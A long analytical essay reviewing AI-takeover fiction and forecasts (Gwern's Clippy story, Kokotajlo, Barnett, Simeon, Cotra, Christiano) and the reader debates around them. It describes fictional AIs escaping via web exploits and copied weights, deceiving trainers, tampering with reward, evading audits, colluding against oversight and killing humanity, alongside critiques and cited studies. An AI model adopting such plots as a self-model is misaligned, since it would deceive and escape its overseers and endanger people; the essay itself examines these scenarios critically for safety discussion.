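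At three in the morning HQU suddenly masters a whole class of tasks. Gwern describes this as grokking, the researchers' word for what happens when a network that already fits its training examples perfectly starts, much later, to apply the underlying rule to new ones. Whether abilities really jump like this, and whether anyone would notice, is a separate question. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It also represents its reward as separate software running on a similar computer. The second idea matters more for the plot because it lets HQU consider changing the program that outputs its reward, as well as trying to earn more.

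The persona step needs only a network that represents itself, its reward and the link between them. It doesn't need consciousness, though Gwern's line "HQU now has an I" sounds like a claim about it. Much later in the story, Gwern writes in a long aside that a descendant of Clippy doesn't really think, plan or want anything, but that the deaths are real. When a LessWrong reader asked whether he meant this, Gwern replied that the aside was mockery with a serious point behind it, which was that a lack of "real" thought matters for safety only if it permanently limits what a system can do.

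### How HQU comes to act as Clippy

Clippy was the animated paperclip that offered help to users of Microsoft Office. Writers on AI risk have a paperclip of their own, an imaginary machine that turns the world into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. Gwern merges the two, and the merger enters HQU's training as follows:

1. HQU receives a passage from an old website, a dialogue with an evil AI named Clippy. The passage describes how a powerful AI may behave well at first and later turn on its makers. MoogleBook's filters remove politically sensitive words, and "paperclip" is not on the list.
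2. To predict Clippy's lines, HQU models Clippy's motives and actions.
3. Clippy's situation resembles HQU's own, since HQU too is going through endless varied tasks with only makeshift safety measures. HQU gives the idea "I am Clippy" a probability of about 0.001%. The idea improves its predictions, and continual learning preserves it.
4. In a later session, a review of a game about paperclips leads HQU to imagine how Clippy's story ends. Clippy takes over the computers that set its reward, raises the reward, and seizes the world so that nobody can ever interrupt those computers.
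5. HQU applies its reward estimator, the part of the network that predicts how much reward a course of action will bring. The estimate is far higher than any reward HQU has ever received.
6. Even a tiny chance of so large a reward is worth a lot on average, so HQU's choices begin to tilt towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers.
7. HQU takes this tilt as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising.

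Steps 2 and 3 build on the fact that a text predictor has to infer what kind of writer produced the text so far. If the opening is badly written, the predictor continues it badly, because bad writers tend to go on writing badly. Gwern's example is a program with subtle security flaws in its first lines, which a model will continue with more flawed code. A predictor that can infer an incompetent programmer from a few lines can presumably infer a scheming AI from a dialogue. In ordinary use, the inferred character lasts only as long as the text and the next prompt brings another one, but HQU carries the character over.

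### Escape, money and search

HQU could not have escaped from a closed laboratory. MoogleBook gives it live internet access because stored copies of websites go stale and the company's own developers could never invent all the odd layouts and faults of real sites. For safety, the company relies on isolation, filtered data, training on human preferences and the fact that nothing very bad has happened so far.

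One of the live sites has a carelessly written form. HQU recognises the style from the millions of programs it has processed, exploits a familiar kind of weakness to take control of the machine behind the form, and copies itself there. The copy is 50 terabytes, but the alarms that should detect such a large transfer don't go off. MoogleBook also has no auditor, who would have found it strange that a model with nearly perfect scores ended a training episode with no reward.

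Clippy, as Gwern now calls the model, doesn't know whether anyone saw it leave. It could improve its chances by hiding for years, but if somebody is already searching, a single copy on one rented machine will not last. It decides to move fast, which Gwern calls the biggest mistake it ever makes. The takeover is fast partly because of this decision, and would have been slower if Clippy had been surer of its secrecy.

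Over the weekend it exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, cashes out several hundred million dollars and rents computers under false identities, spending $50 million an hour. The rented machines are of many kinds and poorly connected, so it cannot use them to train a new model from scratch, and it is unclear how well they could run one. They can still be used for tree search, because separate machines can explore different branches of possible futures and send back only the results.

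Gwern puts a number on the benefit. In games, ten times more computation for search adds something like 200 Elo points, the unit in which chess players are ranked. A player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

per game. With *d* = 200 this gives 76%, close to Gwern's 75%. Clippy has increased its computation more than a hundredfold, which is worth 400 points and raises an even chance to 91%. The formula is sound for chess, where a program can work out exactly what each move does. Clippy searches through its own learned model of the world, and a small error in the model can make a long plan worthless however many plans it compares. Gwern's examples at this point are proving theorems and analysing source code, where a computer can check many of the steps, and there the comparison holds up better than it would for predicting what people will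 do.

Clippy soon finds a flaw in very widely used software and spreads to about a billion devices. It turns researchers and officials against one another online, disables its strongest rival, and uses the captured devices to train a successor a thousand times larger. Governments shut down much of the internet, but too late to have much effect on Clippy. The successor kills everyone with tiny self-copying machines. The story ends with the remaining missiles leaving Earth for the stars, in case someone there might one day interfere with the successor's reward.

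### LevAIthan, the safe system that is too slow

The rival is LevAIthan, a government model about a hundred times the size of HQU. Its builders divide the work among many small models, each less capable than a person. This approach, called factored cognition, breaks a hard question into easy ones, gives each to a separate worker and combines the answers. The small models may communicate only in English, code or some other form that people can read. To keep them from hiding messages in innocent-looking text, the builders regularly replace one at random with a person or an older model whose weights no longer change. The replacement doesn't know any private code the others use, so the code stops working.

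LevAIthan has something in common with Veedrac's swarm, since both get a strong system out of many calls to weaker ones. In Veedrac's version nobody reads what passes between the calls. LevAIthan's builders make sure that people can read all of it, and they pay for this in time. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, which describes how far a process can speed up when one part of it can't. If people do a share *h* of the work and the rest becomes *N* times faster, the whole becomes

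*1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)*

times faster. With people doing 5% of the work, the limit is 20 times, however fast the machines are. Clippy, which waits for nobody, is by then gaining up to 31.7 years of simulated experience per second.

Still, LevAIthan notices that markets and social media are behaving abnormally, and by the end of the day it has rudely told its overseers to push "the big red button". The managers who receive the message have no authority to do so. They are allowed to check for a false alarm, so they restart the whole process, and during the second run Clippy destroys the site with hijacked drones. Gwern blames the humans in the loop for being a bottleneck, and the auditing does take most of a day. But the fatal delay comes after the warning, from a rule about who may act on it. A laboratory could change that rule and keep all the auditing. The episode is better support for the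 claim that safe systems will be slower than for the claim that slower systems must lose.

### The text has changed since March 2022

Gwern has revised the story on gwern.net, and the plot summary here follows the text of June 2026. The commenter who asked about the loops called the model HXU throughout, but in the story it is now HQU. The opening paragraphs preserved on LessWrong mention a few old runs with "anomalously high performance values", which is now "anomalously high gain of function", a phrase from virus research. The LessWrong opening also has HQU, so it has probably been revised too. Another commenter quoted HQU's reasoning as "given even a tiny chance of being Clippy", where the current text has "just" instead of "even". *Clippy²*, an undated blog post that recommends the story, quotes the passage in which HQU compares itself with Clippy. The quoted sentence ends after saying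 that the scenario exactly matches HQU's circumstances, and the current text adds "but with a twist". The story now also includes a joke about Twitter and the name X, which Gwern can't have written before the company changed its name in 2023.

None of these changes affects the persona step, but they make the current text a poor guide to what the first readers read, especially where a reader complains that something is missing. For example, the sentence about copying weights from task to task may not have been there when the commenter asked about it. Another commenter says the Internet Archive holds several copies, and an early one would be better evidence of what people thought in March 2022 than the current text.

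### Does the "I am Clippy" step work?

Readers on LessWrong objected most to the idea that a model could turn evil by reading about evil models. Even some who accepted the sudden jump in ability and the escape through a web form rejected this step.

Step 3 already has a problem. Somebody wrote the Clippy dialogue years before HQU existed, so its next word doesn't depend on whether HQU *is* Clippy. To predict that word, HQU needs a good model of the character, and believing that it is the character doesn't help. Gwern could answer that the belief helps elsewhere, for instance in predicting what MoogleBook's training will punish. But the accurate version of that belief is "I am an AI in training", which doesn't involve paperclips.

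Step 7 has a similar problem. By Bayes's rule, HQU should multiply the odds that it is Clippy by how likely its behaviour would be if it were Clippy, divided by how likely that behaviour would be if it were not. To raise the probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, it needs evidence that is about a hundred times more likely if it is Clippy than if it is not. But HQU leans towards hacking because of a calculation about reward that it would have made either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability should barely change. The step makes more sense as role-play than as inference. A text predictor that has just produced a few Clippy-like lines will tend to produce more, because that is how such texts continue. Gwern's story combines this kind of drift, which requires no estimate of reward, with a calculation that does require one.

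**Comparing rewards.** One reader asked how HQU could compare its own reward with Clippy's, when the two measure unrelated things and either could have an enormous constant built in. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, state the underlying fact. If *R* is a reward function, then

*λR + c*, for any positive *λ* and any *c*,

leaves the best course of action unchanged. So the size of a reward has no meaning outside its own scale. Suppose HQU expects 10 points from its normal task and imagines that Clippy would get a million. At a probability of 0.001% the Clippy plan is also worth 10 points, an exact tie. Multiply Clippy's scale by a thousand, which changes nothing about what Clippy would do, and the plan is suddenly worth 10,000.

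The objection would be fatal if HQU mixed two scales, but on a closer reading it uses only one, because Gwern has HQU apply its own estimator to the future it imagined for Clippy. That answers the objection, but the estimate itself is doubtful. The estimator learned from games and web tasks, none of which resembled conquering the world and then rewriting the reward. Its output for such a case could be huge, tiny or meaningless, and Gwern makes it huge.

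The same reader also asked why HQU would want to maximise expected reward. Reinforcement learning produces a system that does the kind of thing that earned reward in the past, and HQU had never been rewarded for taking over the world.

The best reply depends on how the system learns. In a model-free method, training adjusts the network's habits directly, and nothing in the network needs to represent reward. The reader's description fits this well. A model-based system learns to predict what will happen and how much reward will follow, and it picks actions by comparing these predictions. It can choose an action it has never been rewarded for, as a chess program does when it finds a new sacrifice. Gwern makes HQU model-based, with a predictor of final reward modelled on DeepMind's MuZero, though readers disputed what the MuZero paper shows. So the objection is weaker against HQU than against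 a chatbot that learned habits from human ratings. It still has some force, because a system that can predict a reward doesn't necessarily pursue it above everything else. People can predict pleasure quite well, and many of them would still refuse to leave their families for a machine that supplied it without end.

**Friendly stories.** One reader suggested that if a story can turn HQU into Clippy, people could fill the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI and let the model recognise itself in those. Another reader had already posted a long comment addressed to a future model, insisting that any AI in training was more likely to be CelestAI, a benevolent ruler from *My Little Pony* fan fiction, because the internet has more text about ponies than about paperclips. Gwern's story mentions CelestAI as a candidate, but HQU passes it over.

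Another reader replied that recognition isn't enough. Clippy's plan attracts HQU because it would bring a great deal of reward, while a friendly AI's complicated aims would bring HQU no particular reward. The first reader then proposed tempting the model with a friendly story that offered an even larger reward. This is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite prize outweighs any ordinary concern. A third reader doubted that this would work, because learning systems usually discount later rewards, which limits the total.

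That answer also counts against Gwern's own plot. If each step can bring at most *r* and every further step counts for *γ* times the one before it, the total future reward can't exceed *r/(1 − γ)*. With *γ* = 0.999, the ceiling is 1,000*r*. At HQU's initial probability of 0.001%, conquering the world is then worth at most 0.01*r*, less than a single good move in an ordinary game. For the wager to be worthwhile, HQU must hardly discount the future at all, or it must expect to raise *r* itself by rewriting the reward. Gwern's plot uses the second option, so it depends on how HQU's estimator treats a reward that HQU has altered.

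Someone else argued that HQU could try being good first. If it behaved like a friendly AI and later found out that it was Clippy, it could still make the paperclips, but it could not undo the opposite mistake. The reply was that HQU is already fairly sure about its reward and could quickly learn more. It might well decide that a takeover was too risky, offer people a deal, or merely pretend to be friendly. These possibilities, not all of them reassuring, make the outcome less certain than it is in the story.

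A reader who claimed no expertise asked why Clippy bothers with the world at all, since once it controls the number that records its reward, it could set that number to infinity and be finished. Someone replied that HQU predicts the result using its present number format, which may have no way to represent infinity. The reader then remembered that the standard computer format for decimal numbers does have a value for infinity. If the reward is instead stored as a whole number of fixed size, a total that grows too large can roll over and become negative.

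Another commenter pointed out that the reply also undermines the motive for the takeover. If HQU can't value a future reward that doesn't fit its present number format, it can't value the enlarged finite reward either, so it has no reason to seize control. If it can value infinity, any plan with a positive probability of reaching an infinite reward has infinite expected value. A careful plan and a nearly hopeless one are then equally good, and the model has no reason to prefer either. The commenter concluded that one might have to assume finite rewards. Gwern's Clippy does behave as if its rewards were finite and kept adding up, since it goes to great lengths to keep its computers running. The assumption is coherent, but Gwern never argues for it in the story.

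A different commenter found HQU's motive unconvincing but thought that almost any other badly chosen reward could replace it. A reply to this comment gives what may be the best reading of the passage, in which HQU doesn't need to believe that it is Clippy. HQU reads about an AI in a similar position that gained a lot of reward by taking over, evaluates the same plan for itself, and gets a high number from its estimator. The dialogue then serves as a source of ideas, so the story no longer needs the probabilities in steps 3 and 7, and the objections to them no longer apply. The question about reinforced habits and the doubt about the estimator remain, and this version of the story depends entirely on how they are resolved.

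One reader defended Gwern, saying that nobody had called this particular failure likely and that the story was meant to show how nearly every reason for thinking AI will stay safe can fail. Another thought the mechanism very implausible but was still nervous because search engines and web crawlers could find the story, and asked whether Gwern could block them and have the Internet Archive delete its copies.

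Experiments have since given that worry some support. In "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained some models further on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to cheating for reward, and others on documents that denied it. None of the documents demonstrated cheating. Models trained on the first kind became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and they occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their own code, though standard later training removed the most serious behaviour. In "Alignment Pretraining" (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models' choices worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned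 choices from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The results give some support to the reader who wanted to fill the internet with friendly stories. Gwern was right that a model can pick up dispositions from descriptions of AI, but these models shifted towards the behaviour that the text described, and the experiments did not require any model to calculate that a takeover would benefit it.

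## The view that developers build the agent on purpose

In Gwern's story, MoogleBook adds tasks with rewards because a system that acts is worth more to a company than one that only predicts. Other writers build their plots around this commercial decision. If people will pay for software that does things for them, developers will keep giving language models memory, tools and aims until they have a working agent. This can happen without a user running a careless script or a model picking up an odd idea from its training text.

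If the developers in a takeover story build the agent on purpose, its existence is easier to believe but its escape is harder to believe. The company has tested the agent, knows roughly what it can do, and has reasons to watch it. The writer still has to explain why the agent does something the company didn't want and why nobody stops it in time.

### A future history, one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) contains the first half and leaves out the second. Since each year in it takes the earlier ones as given, the chance of the whole history, with *Y22* standing for the account of 2022 and so on, is

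*P(Y22) × P(Y23 | Y22) × … × P(Y26 | Y22, …, Y25)*,

where the upright bar means "given". Writing forwards helps to keep each factor high, but the product still shrinks. If every year had an even chance of going roughly as he wrote it, the complete history would have a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

Kokotajlo had several reasons for accepting this. In his introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, he complained that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He liked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's catastrophe stories but wanted them to include dates and numbers. He also quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, because Shlegeris couldn't write a consistent version himself unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast. Kokotajlo admitted that he had kept some implausible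 steps because he had no better ones, and he expected events to diverge from his account quickly. He invited critics to write their own history from 2021 in as much detail.

His word for a scaffold that links many calls to a model is "bureaucracy". As he explained to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he got there by asking what developers would obviously do next:

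1. They have models that predict text, so they retrain them to write text for people, which gives chatbots.
2. They train the chatbots to write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, and to search the web.
3. They combine several models, so that one calls another and a third reviews the work.

In Kokotajlo's history, it is easy by 2024 to build a bureaucracy of model calls that does something impressive, but for most tasks nobody can make it work acceptably every time. In some bureaucracies, each call writes notes for the next until the system drifts off task and produces gibberish. By 2025, making models bigger has gone out of fashion, and developers instead run them for longer in bureaucracies and look for ways to train the whole arrangement. These systems work badly for years and get better because companies pay people to improve them, whereas Veedrac's loop, in its worst branch, improves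 itself within a single run.

In his history, the other route to an agent is training on games. Language models learn to play many of them, including Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. In 2026 this leads to assistants that can use a computer, browse the web, work for long periods and chat with their users.

Users also keep asking the chatbots whether they have feelings and what they want. The companies first train them to give bland denials, but Kokotajlo guessed that competition would eventually favour more interesting answers. He used the term "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx, for the shared story that develops.

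Much of the rest is about propaganda. Political campaigns train models to shift opinions, and they measure success by polling people who have seen the material rather than by counting clicks. A newsfeed algorithm is rewarded for lowering the chance that a user will write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. By 2026, Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of software. In these passages, the harm comes from the owners of AI that does what they want.

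In the story, the AIs of 2024 don't attempt clever deception, so nobody gets an obvious warning. A year later, safety researchers set up situations in which a model seems able to gain by betraying people, and then argue about the results. The results are confusing because, if a persistent questioner can get a model to profess a religion, its willingness to press a button that kills everyone may not mean much either. The story doesn't include a takeover, but Kokotajlo and several co-authors described one in a 2025 sequel, *AI 2027*.

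### How the forecasts turned out

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a LessWrong reader named Jonny, who listed every claim in the sections on 2022 to 2024 that was specific enough to judge.

| Year | Claims judged | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous | Fully right | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
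| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 44% |
| All | 35 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 54% |

Jonny's published totals counted 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong, which doesn't match the yearly figures. A commenter noticed the error but incorrectly changed the total to 37. The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when the claims about each year build on guesses about the year before.

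Jonny gave each claim a correctness score *c* from 0 to 2 and a difficulty score *d* from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and multiplied them:

*smartness = c × d*.

The average was 3.37. Earlier graders gave Isaac Asimov 2.50 on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison makes Kokotajlo look better than it should. Every claim that Jonny marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo had not missed anything that experts already agreed on.

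These scores are less reliable than they look. Jonny spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and did not check them all carefully. Jonny was among other things most impressed by the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counted it as a miss because developers did train some. Jonny was also highly impressed by the claim that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. He first compared this with a model that had used less than a tenth as much, until a reader pointed to xAI's Grok-2, which used 3 × 10^25.

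In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as predicted, an AI played Diplomacy well three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted flood of propaganda didn't come. Alexander's praise is not independent, because he co-wrote the sequel and was introducing it at the time. Collier's opinion is more useful, because she had found parts of *AI 2027* implausible and still told Kokotajlo that the accuracy of the earlier piece made her uneasy.

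Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been right to predict agents that browse, use a computer and run for long periods, but "totally wrong" to predict that developers would produce them by training models on games. Developers instead built training environments from mathematics, programming and web research problems. He had not considered the cost of processing video games, or how little extra revenue a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring. He had correctly seen that companies would train agents to make money, but he did not apply the same reasoning to their choice of training tasks.

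Kokotajlo conceded that he had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he remained unsure how much covert influence goes unmeasured. One reader of the interview argued that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion below the level of politics. That argument defends a much vaguer forecast than the one Kokotajlo made. He had predicted a visible split into rival software worlds, which didn't happen.

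Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, called Kokotajlo's 2021 story surprisingly prescient for predicting both the elaborate scaffolds and their trouble acting reliably, but wondered whether a well-informed insider would have found it a little boring. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. His success may therefore reflect what the people building the systems already expected more than unusual foresight, which supports the view that they were building agents on purpose.

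It gives much weaker support to the idea that the agents will then take over. Kokotajlo described the 2021 piece as a forecast of fairly ordinary growth in ability, and the sequel as an attempt to predict something inherently harder. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, put progress on the measures it could quantify at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

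### A chatbot that learns about its trainers

In Kokotajlo's story, companies get assistants that do more or less what customers want. Peter Barnett's "A Story of AI Risk: InstructGPT-N", from 2022, describes how training a model to be useful could also give it aims of its own. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback, and the N stands for some later model in that line. The story leads up to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because it intends to behave differently afterwards. Barnett called the story a "minimum example" that contained the core of the problem, but said it was not the case he thought most likely. He expected real systems to learn from more than text, and several powerful ones to act in the world at once. He later wrote that he considers deceptive alignment less central.

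The developer starts with ordinary pretraining of a network on a large part of the internet, scientific papers, novels, code and chat logs. The network learns a lot about psychology, programming and how people train language models. It is still a poor assistant because it has learned to imitate text, including the work of beginner programmers and bad historians. The developer therefore trains it further on human feedback. A person asks a series of questions, such as what can replace the eggs in a vegan cake and how that will change the flavour, and rates the answers. As with WebGPT, the reward comes from a second model that predicts the ratings.

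Barnett then asks what procedure the network might have learned if it gets high ratings. He lists five candidates and adds that there are probably others:

1. A collection of rules of thumb that works well on this kind of question, without any search for the best answer.
2. A search for the answer that a person would like most.
3. A search for the answer to which a person would give the highest reward.
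4. The same search, but with the added knowledge that the person is under contract to train an AI and that "I" am that AI.
5. A search for the answer that will keep the trainer from changing the model or switching it off, so that after training it can bring about some state of the world, *X*.

The danger lies in the difficulty of telling the fourth from the fifth. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the reward, and *T* the fact that this person is training this model. The fourth procedure picks the answer with the highest value of

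*E[R | a, T]*,

which is the expected reward given the answer and the situation. The fifth picks the answer with the highest value of

*P(X | a, T)*,

the probability of getting *X*. If low ratings would lead the trainer to alter the model, then during training the best way to get *X* is to earn high ratings. Both procedures then give the same answers and receive the same reward, so the ratings can't distinguish between them. They come apart once training ends.

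Barnett expects training to push a network down this list. As the questions become more varied, it gets harder to fit a separate rule for each into a limited number of parameters, so training should favor a general search. More exact objectives also earn more reward, so a model that considers who the raters are and what biases they have will outscore one that merely tries to be likeable. Considering the raters in this way requires a self-model, which is a concept of itself as a particular model in a particular training process, rather than just general knowledge that such models exist.

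Barnett's model comes to represent itself as an AI in training, which is more convincing than HQU's belief that it is Clippy. The self-description is true and could raise the model's score even if no question ever mentions AI. Barnett adds that if training works roughly like updating on evidence, it should favor a true hypothesis. The step from rules of thumb to search is less convincing. Veedrac's narrator, describing the same family of models in the same year, assumed that the network was a collection of tricks and would stay one.

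The model also needs an aim worth deceiving people for. In Barnett's example, a rater who likes flowers gives more reward to answers that lead to more flowers in the world. The model comes to value flowers for their own sake, and from then on it treats the trainers' wishes only as an obstacle. An error in the reward model early in training could have a similar effect, and correcting it afterwards would be too late to help.

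The rater in this example sees only text on a screen and can't reward actual flowers, so training would more directly strengthen a habit of writing cheerfully about gardens. Such a habit doesn't include a plan to protect itself. The claim that later corrections come too late depends on the order of events. If the trainers notice the flowers before the model understands that it is in training, they can lower the ratings and train the habit away. Barnett's outcome requires the model to acquire a lasting aim and understand its situation before the ratings correct that aim.

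One argument Barnett considered was that any model that plans towards a goal has a reason to hide it unless the goal is exactly the intended one, and that wrong goals far outnumber right ones. The opposing argument was that a deceptive procedure is more complicated, because it has to keep track of what it wants as well as what people want. He found the balance unclear but leaned towards a misaligned result, partly because a deceptive model would resist removal. The count of possible goals is weak evidence, because training doesn't draw goals at random. It starts from a network that already represents human wishes in detail and rewards it for satisfying them. Opinion on the forum varied widely, and one post from February 2023 was titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default".

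Barnett's model never gets a computer of its own, a bank account or a chance to escape. At worst, it lies dormant or manipulates its trainer through its answers so that further training makes it worse. He promised a follow-up on what confused him and why his picture might be wrong. His account doesn't fully explain how people lose control, but it offers a reason why a company that builds an agent on purpose might fail to discover through testing what it has built.

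### A company that trains its model to make money

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, by the LessWrong user Simeon, starts with similar training and continues until everyone is dead. An American company called Magma (the name Cotra had given to the company in her argument) builds the model, and the story has five phases:

1. **Training.** Magma trains a very large model for two months in the manner of PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022. Then it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or from the ratings of another AI (RLAIF). The model learns to operate web pages in the manner of ACT, a system from the company Adept, and it learns programming partly through tree search. Magma also trains it to find its own weaknesses, which teaches it a lot about hacking and about Magma's defences.
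2. **Profit.** Magma rewards the model for making a company's profits as large as possible, over episodes that last an hour. It begins in a simulated economy and goes on to a real firm, AI Test LLC, with a terminal, a live internet connection and very little monitoring.
3. **Hacking.** The model tries robbing a small Nigerian bank through its website. This brings in far more than any honest business had, so training strengthens the behaviour, and the model moves on to more banks. When a limit on its web requests gets in the way, it takes over a data centre in Montana and starts a second copy of itself, which attacks American banks. Another copy, in China, manipulates markets.
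4. **Discovery.** Twenty hours after the first hack, developers look into an odd overnight change in the model's traffic. Switching off the original takes a couple of hours, and getting the government to shut down the Montana centre takes eight more. After another ten hours, experts realise that there are further copies in China, Iran and Europe.
5. **Failed coordination.** The United States can't persuade the other countries to switch off their servers. Copies in China and Iran strike deals with the governments there, which let them use local computers to destabilise America. Within a few weeks the system has designed robots that can replace people, and it kills everyone so that nothing will interfere with the balance of AI Test's bank account.

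Simeon's third phase avoids the objection that HQU had never received a reward for taking over anything, because Simeon's model does receive rewards for theft. The rewards are small at first and then larger, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior. The company's mistake is also an ordinary one, since it measured profit without deducting anything for crime.

The story supports its ending less well. Magma trained the model on hourly profit, and that training did not reward concern for a bank balance in a thousand years. A model that steals to get as much as possible by the end of the hour could do great damage, but it has no reason to spend weeks building robots.

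Simeon concluded from writing the story that as long as a model is only about as capable as people, nearly any takeover requires it to copy its weights to computers outside the developer's control, since otherwise the developer can turn it off. Protecting the weights from the model itself could therefore be extremely valuable, if anyone can do it. The timetable in phase 4 supports this, because Magma stops the original soon after discovering the problem and the copies cause the rest of the disaster. But the story gives the least detail about the step this protection would have to prevent, and Simeon never explains how the weights get from Magma to Montana.

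The story is a borderline case for this period. Simeon posted it in 2023 and wrote that most of it was already four months old. It compares Magma's training to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so at least that passage was written after the release. The methods it names were all public by then, and it required less guesswork about them than a story from 2021. Its readers also knew more by the time they commented. They mention GPT-4 and ChaosGPT, a program from spring 2023 that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity, so their comments don't show what people found plausible in 2022.

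The longest comment came from a reader who praised the detail and remained extremely sceptical. Many takeover stories contain a moment when a miracle occurs, the reader wrote, and this one mostly avoids it. The reader had three objections:

- A company can have a model search for its own weaknesses without *rewarding* it for finding them, and rewarding it would look reckless even to people who aren't paranoid.
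- Training a model to maximise profit is vastly harder than training it to write code. Researchers struggle to simulate a walking robot with six motors well enough for its skills to carry over to a real one. A realistic simulation of a company would have to include the whole economy around it.
- Nobody would put such a model to work in the real world without watching it closely. Even poor PhD students watch their robots like hawks, and a company would have other language models looking for misbehaviour too.

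The reader considered the second objection the central one. The reply was that language models train on such a wide range of material that they should generalise to nearby situations, and that robotics depends more on small details than business plans do. Language models could also judge the results of long tasks, which would supply a reward where no simulation exists. The reply to the first objection was that such training was indeed not very likely, but that somebody would do it if it were useful. On monitoring, some machine learning engineers had said that they sometimes leave a training run alone for a day.

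The sceptic was largely right about the simulated economy. According to Kokotajlo, developers training agents in 2025 used narrower problems from mathematics, programming and web research. But Simeon's plot needs only a model that is good at hacking, has internet access and is rewarded for some result that hacking can bring about. A programming task with a badly written test could provide that reward without the simulation. The answer about monitoring is plausible for a quiet experiment, but much less so for a company's most advanced model while it is spending real money.

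Another commenter was more alarmed by people than by the model, because users were already connecting language models to the web, file systems and robots without testing, and a criminal could use an agent trained to find weaknesses. This version of the story requires neither a profit-maximising model nor an accident. Someone else asked for stories about a benevolent takeover. A reply suggested that most of the plot could stay the same, because an AI would first need to gain power quickly, whatever it wanted to do for humanity.

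### Losing control without an escape

Ajeya Cotra's argument of July 2022 falls between Barnett's and Simeon's. In her scenario, a company called Magma uses human feedback to train a model, Alex, on a very wide range of computer work. Like Barnett's model, Alex comes to understand how its training works. Human raters make mistakes and sometimes prefer a flattering or misleading answer to an honest one, so training rewards Alex for doing whatever earns a high rating, including deceiving the raters when they won't notice. Barnett's story requires the model to acquire a stray aim such as flowers. Cotra's argument also works if Alex cares only about its reward, because the safest way to keep the reward high is to take control of it from the people who assign it. Alex doesn't need to break out of Magma either, since the company finds it useful and puts many copies to work.

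In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from 2021, no single model or company is to blame. Machine learning systems run factories, manage investments, design weapons and build further systems, until people can no longer judge the work itself, only its results. Early failures are easy to fix. For example, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report. People respond by penalizing any fraud they discover later and adding more cameras and audits.

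Each repair trains the systems to make sure no problem shows up in a report. For a long time this has the same effect as preventing problems. Meanwhile, machines come to build and run the sensors, the communications and the regulators, and people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Any country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. In the end the systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with images of perfect news, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

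No AI system in Christiano's story copies its weights out of a laboratory, so the protection that Simeon recommends would not have helped. Simeon limits the claim to models of roughly human ability, so the two stories don't strictly contradict each other. But together they suggest that secure weights keep people safe only as long as people can and will switch the systems off. For years, the society in Christiano's story is able to switch them off but chooses not to, because the results are good and the competition is fierce.

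Christiano made the alignment problem in this story somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he actually expected, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that in reality there would be chaos much earlier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft. He also expected some researchers, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find the story very implausible because its systems keep caring about how things look to people right to the end. If the systems instead came to care about their own reward, or pretended to cooperate for the sake of some other goal, he thought the failure would usually come sooner and would not require them to deceive every sensor in the world.

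## How readers judged the Clippy story

Christiano could only guess how other researchers would take his story, but readers argued about Gwern's at length on public forums. These readers had chosen to read a long piece of fiction about AI takeover, and many of them did so on a site whose users already worried about the subject. Nobody seems to have asked a broader group how likely they found the plot. The discussions therefore show which objections people raised and how well Gwern could answer them, but they are weak evidence of how many people believed the story.

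### Comments, curation and votes

Gwern posted the opening of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on LessWrong on 9 March 2022, with a link to the rest. Much of the comment thread is praise, a good part of it for the writing. One commenter thought the story must be the most cutting-edge "pseudo-technical depiction" of an AI takeover then available. Another was impressed that every link seemed to lead to a clear example of feasibility, but also mentioned keeping up with machine learning mostly by following Gwern, so that reader's confidence in the plot was hardly independent of its author.

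Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, curated the post, which means selecting it for the site's wider readership. Ruby liked that the story was fiction and hoped that all stories even vaguely like it would remain so, but gave no opinion on the plot in the curation notice.

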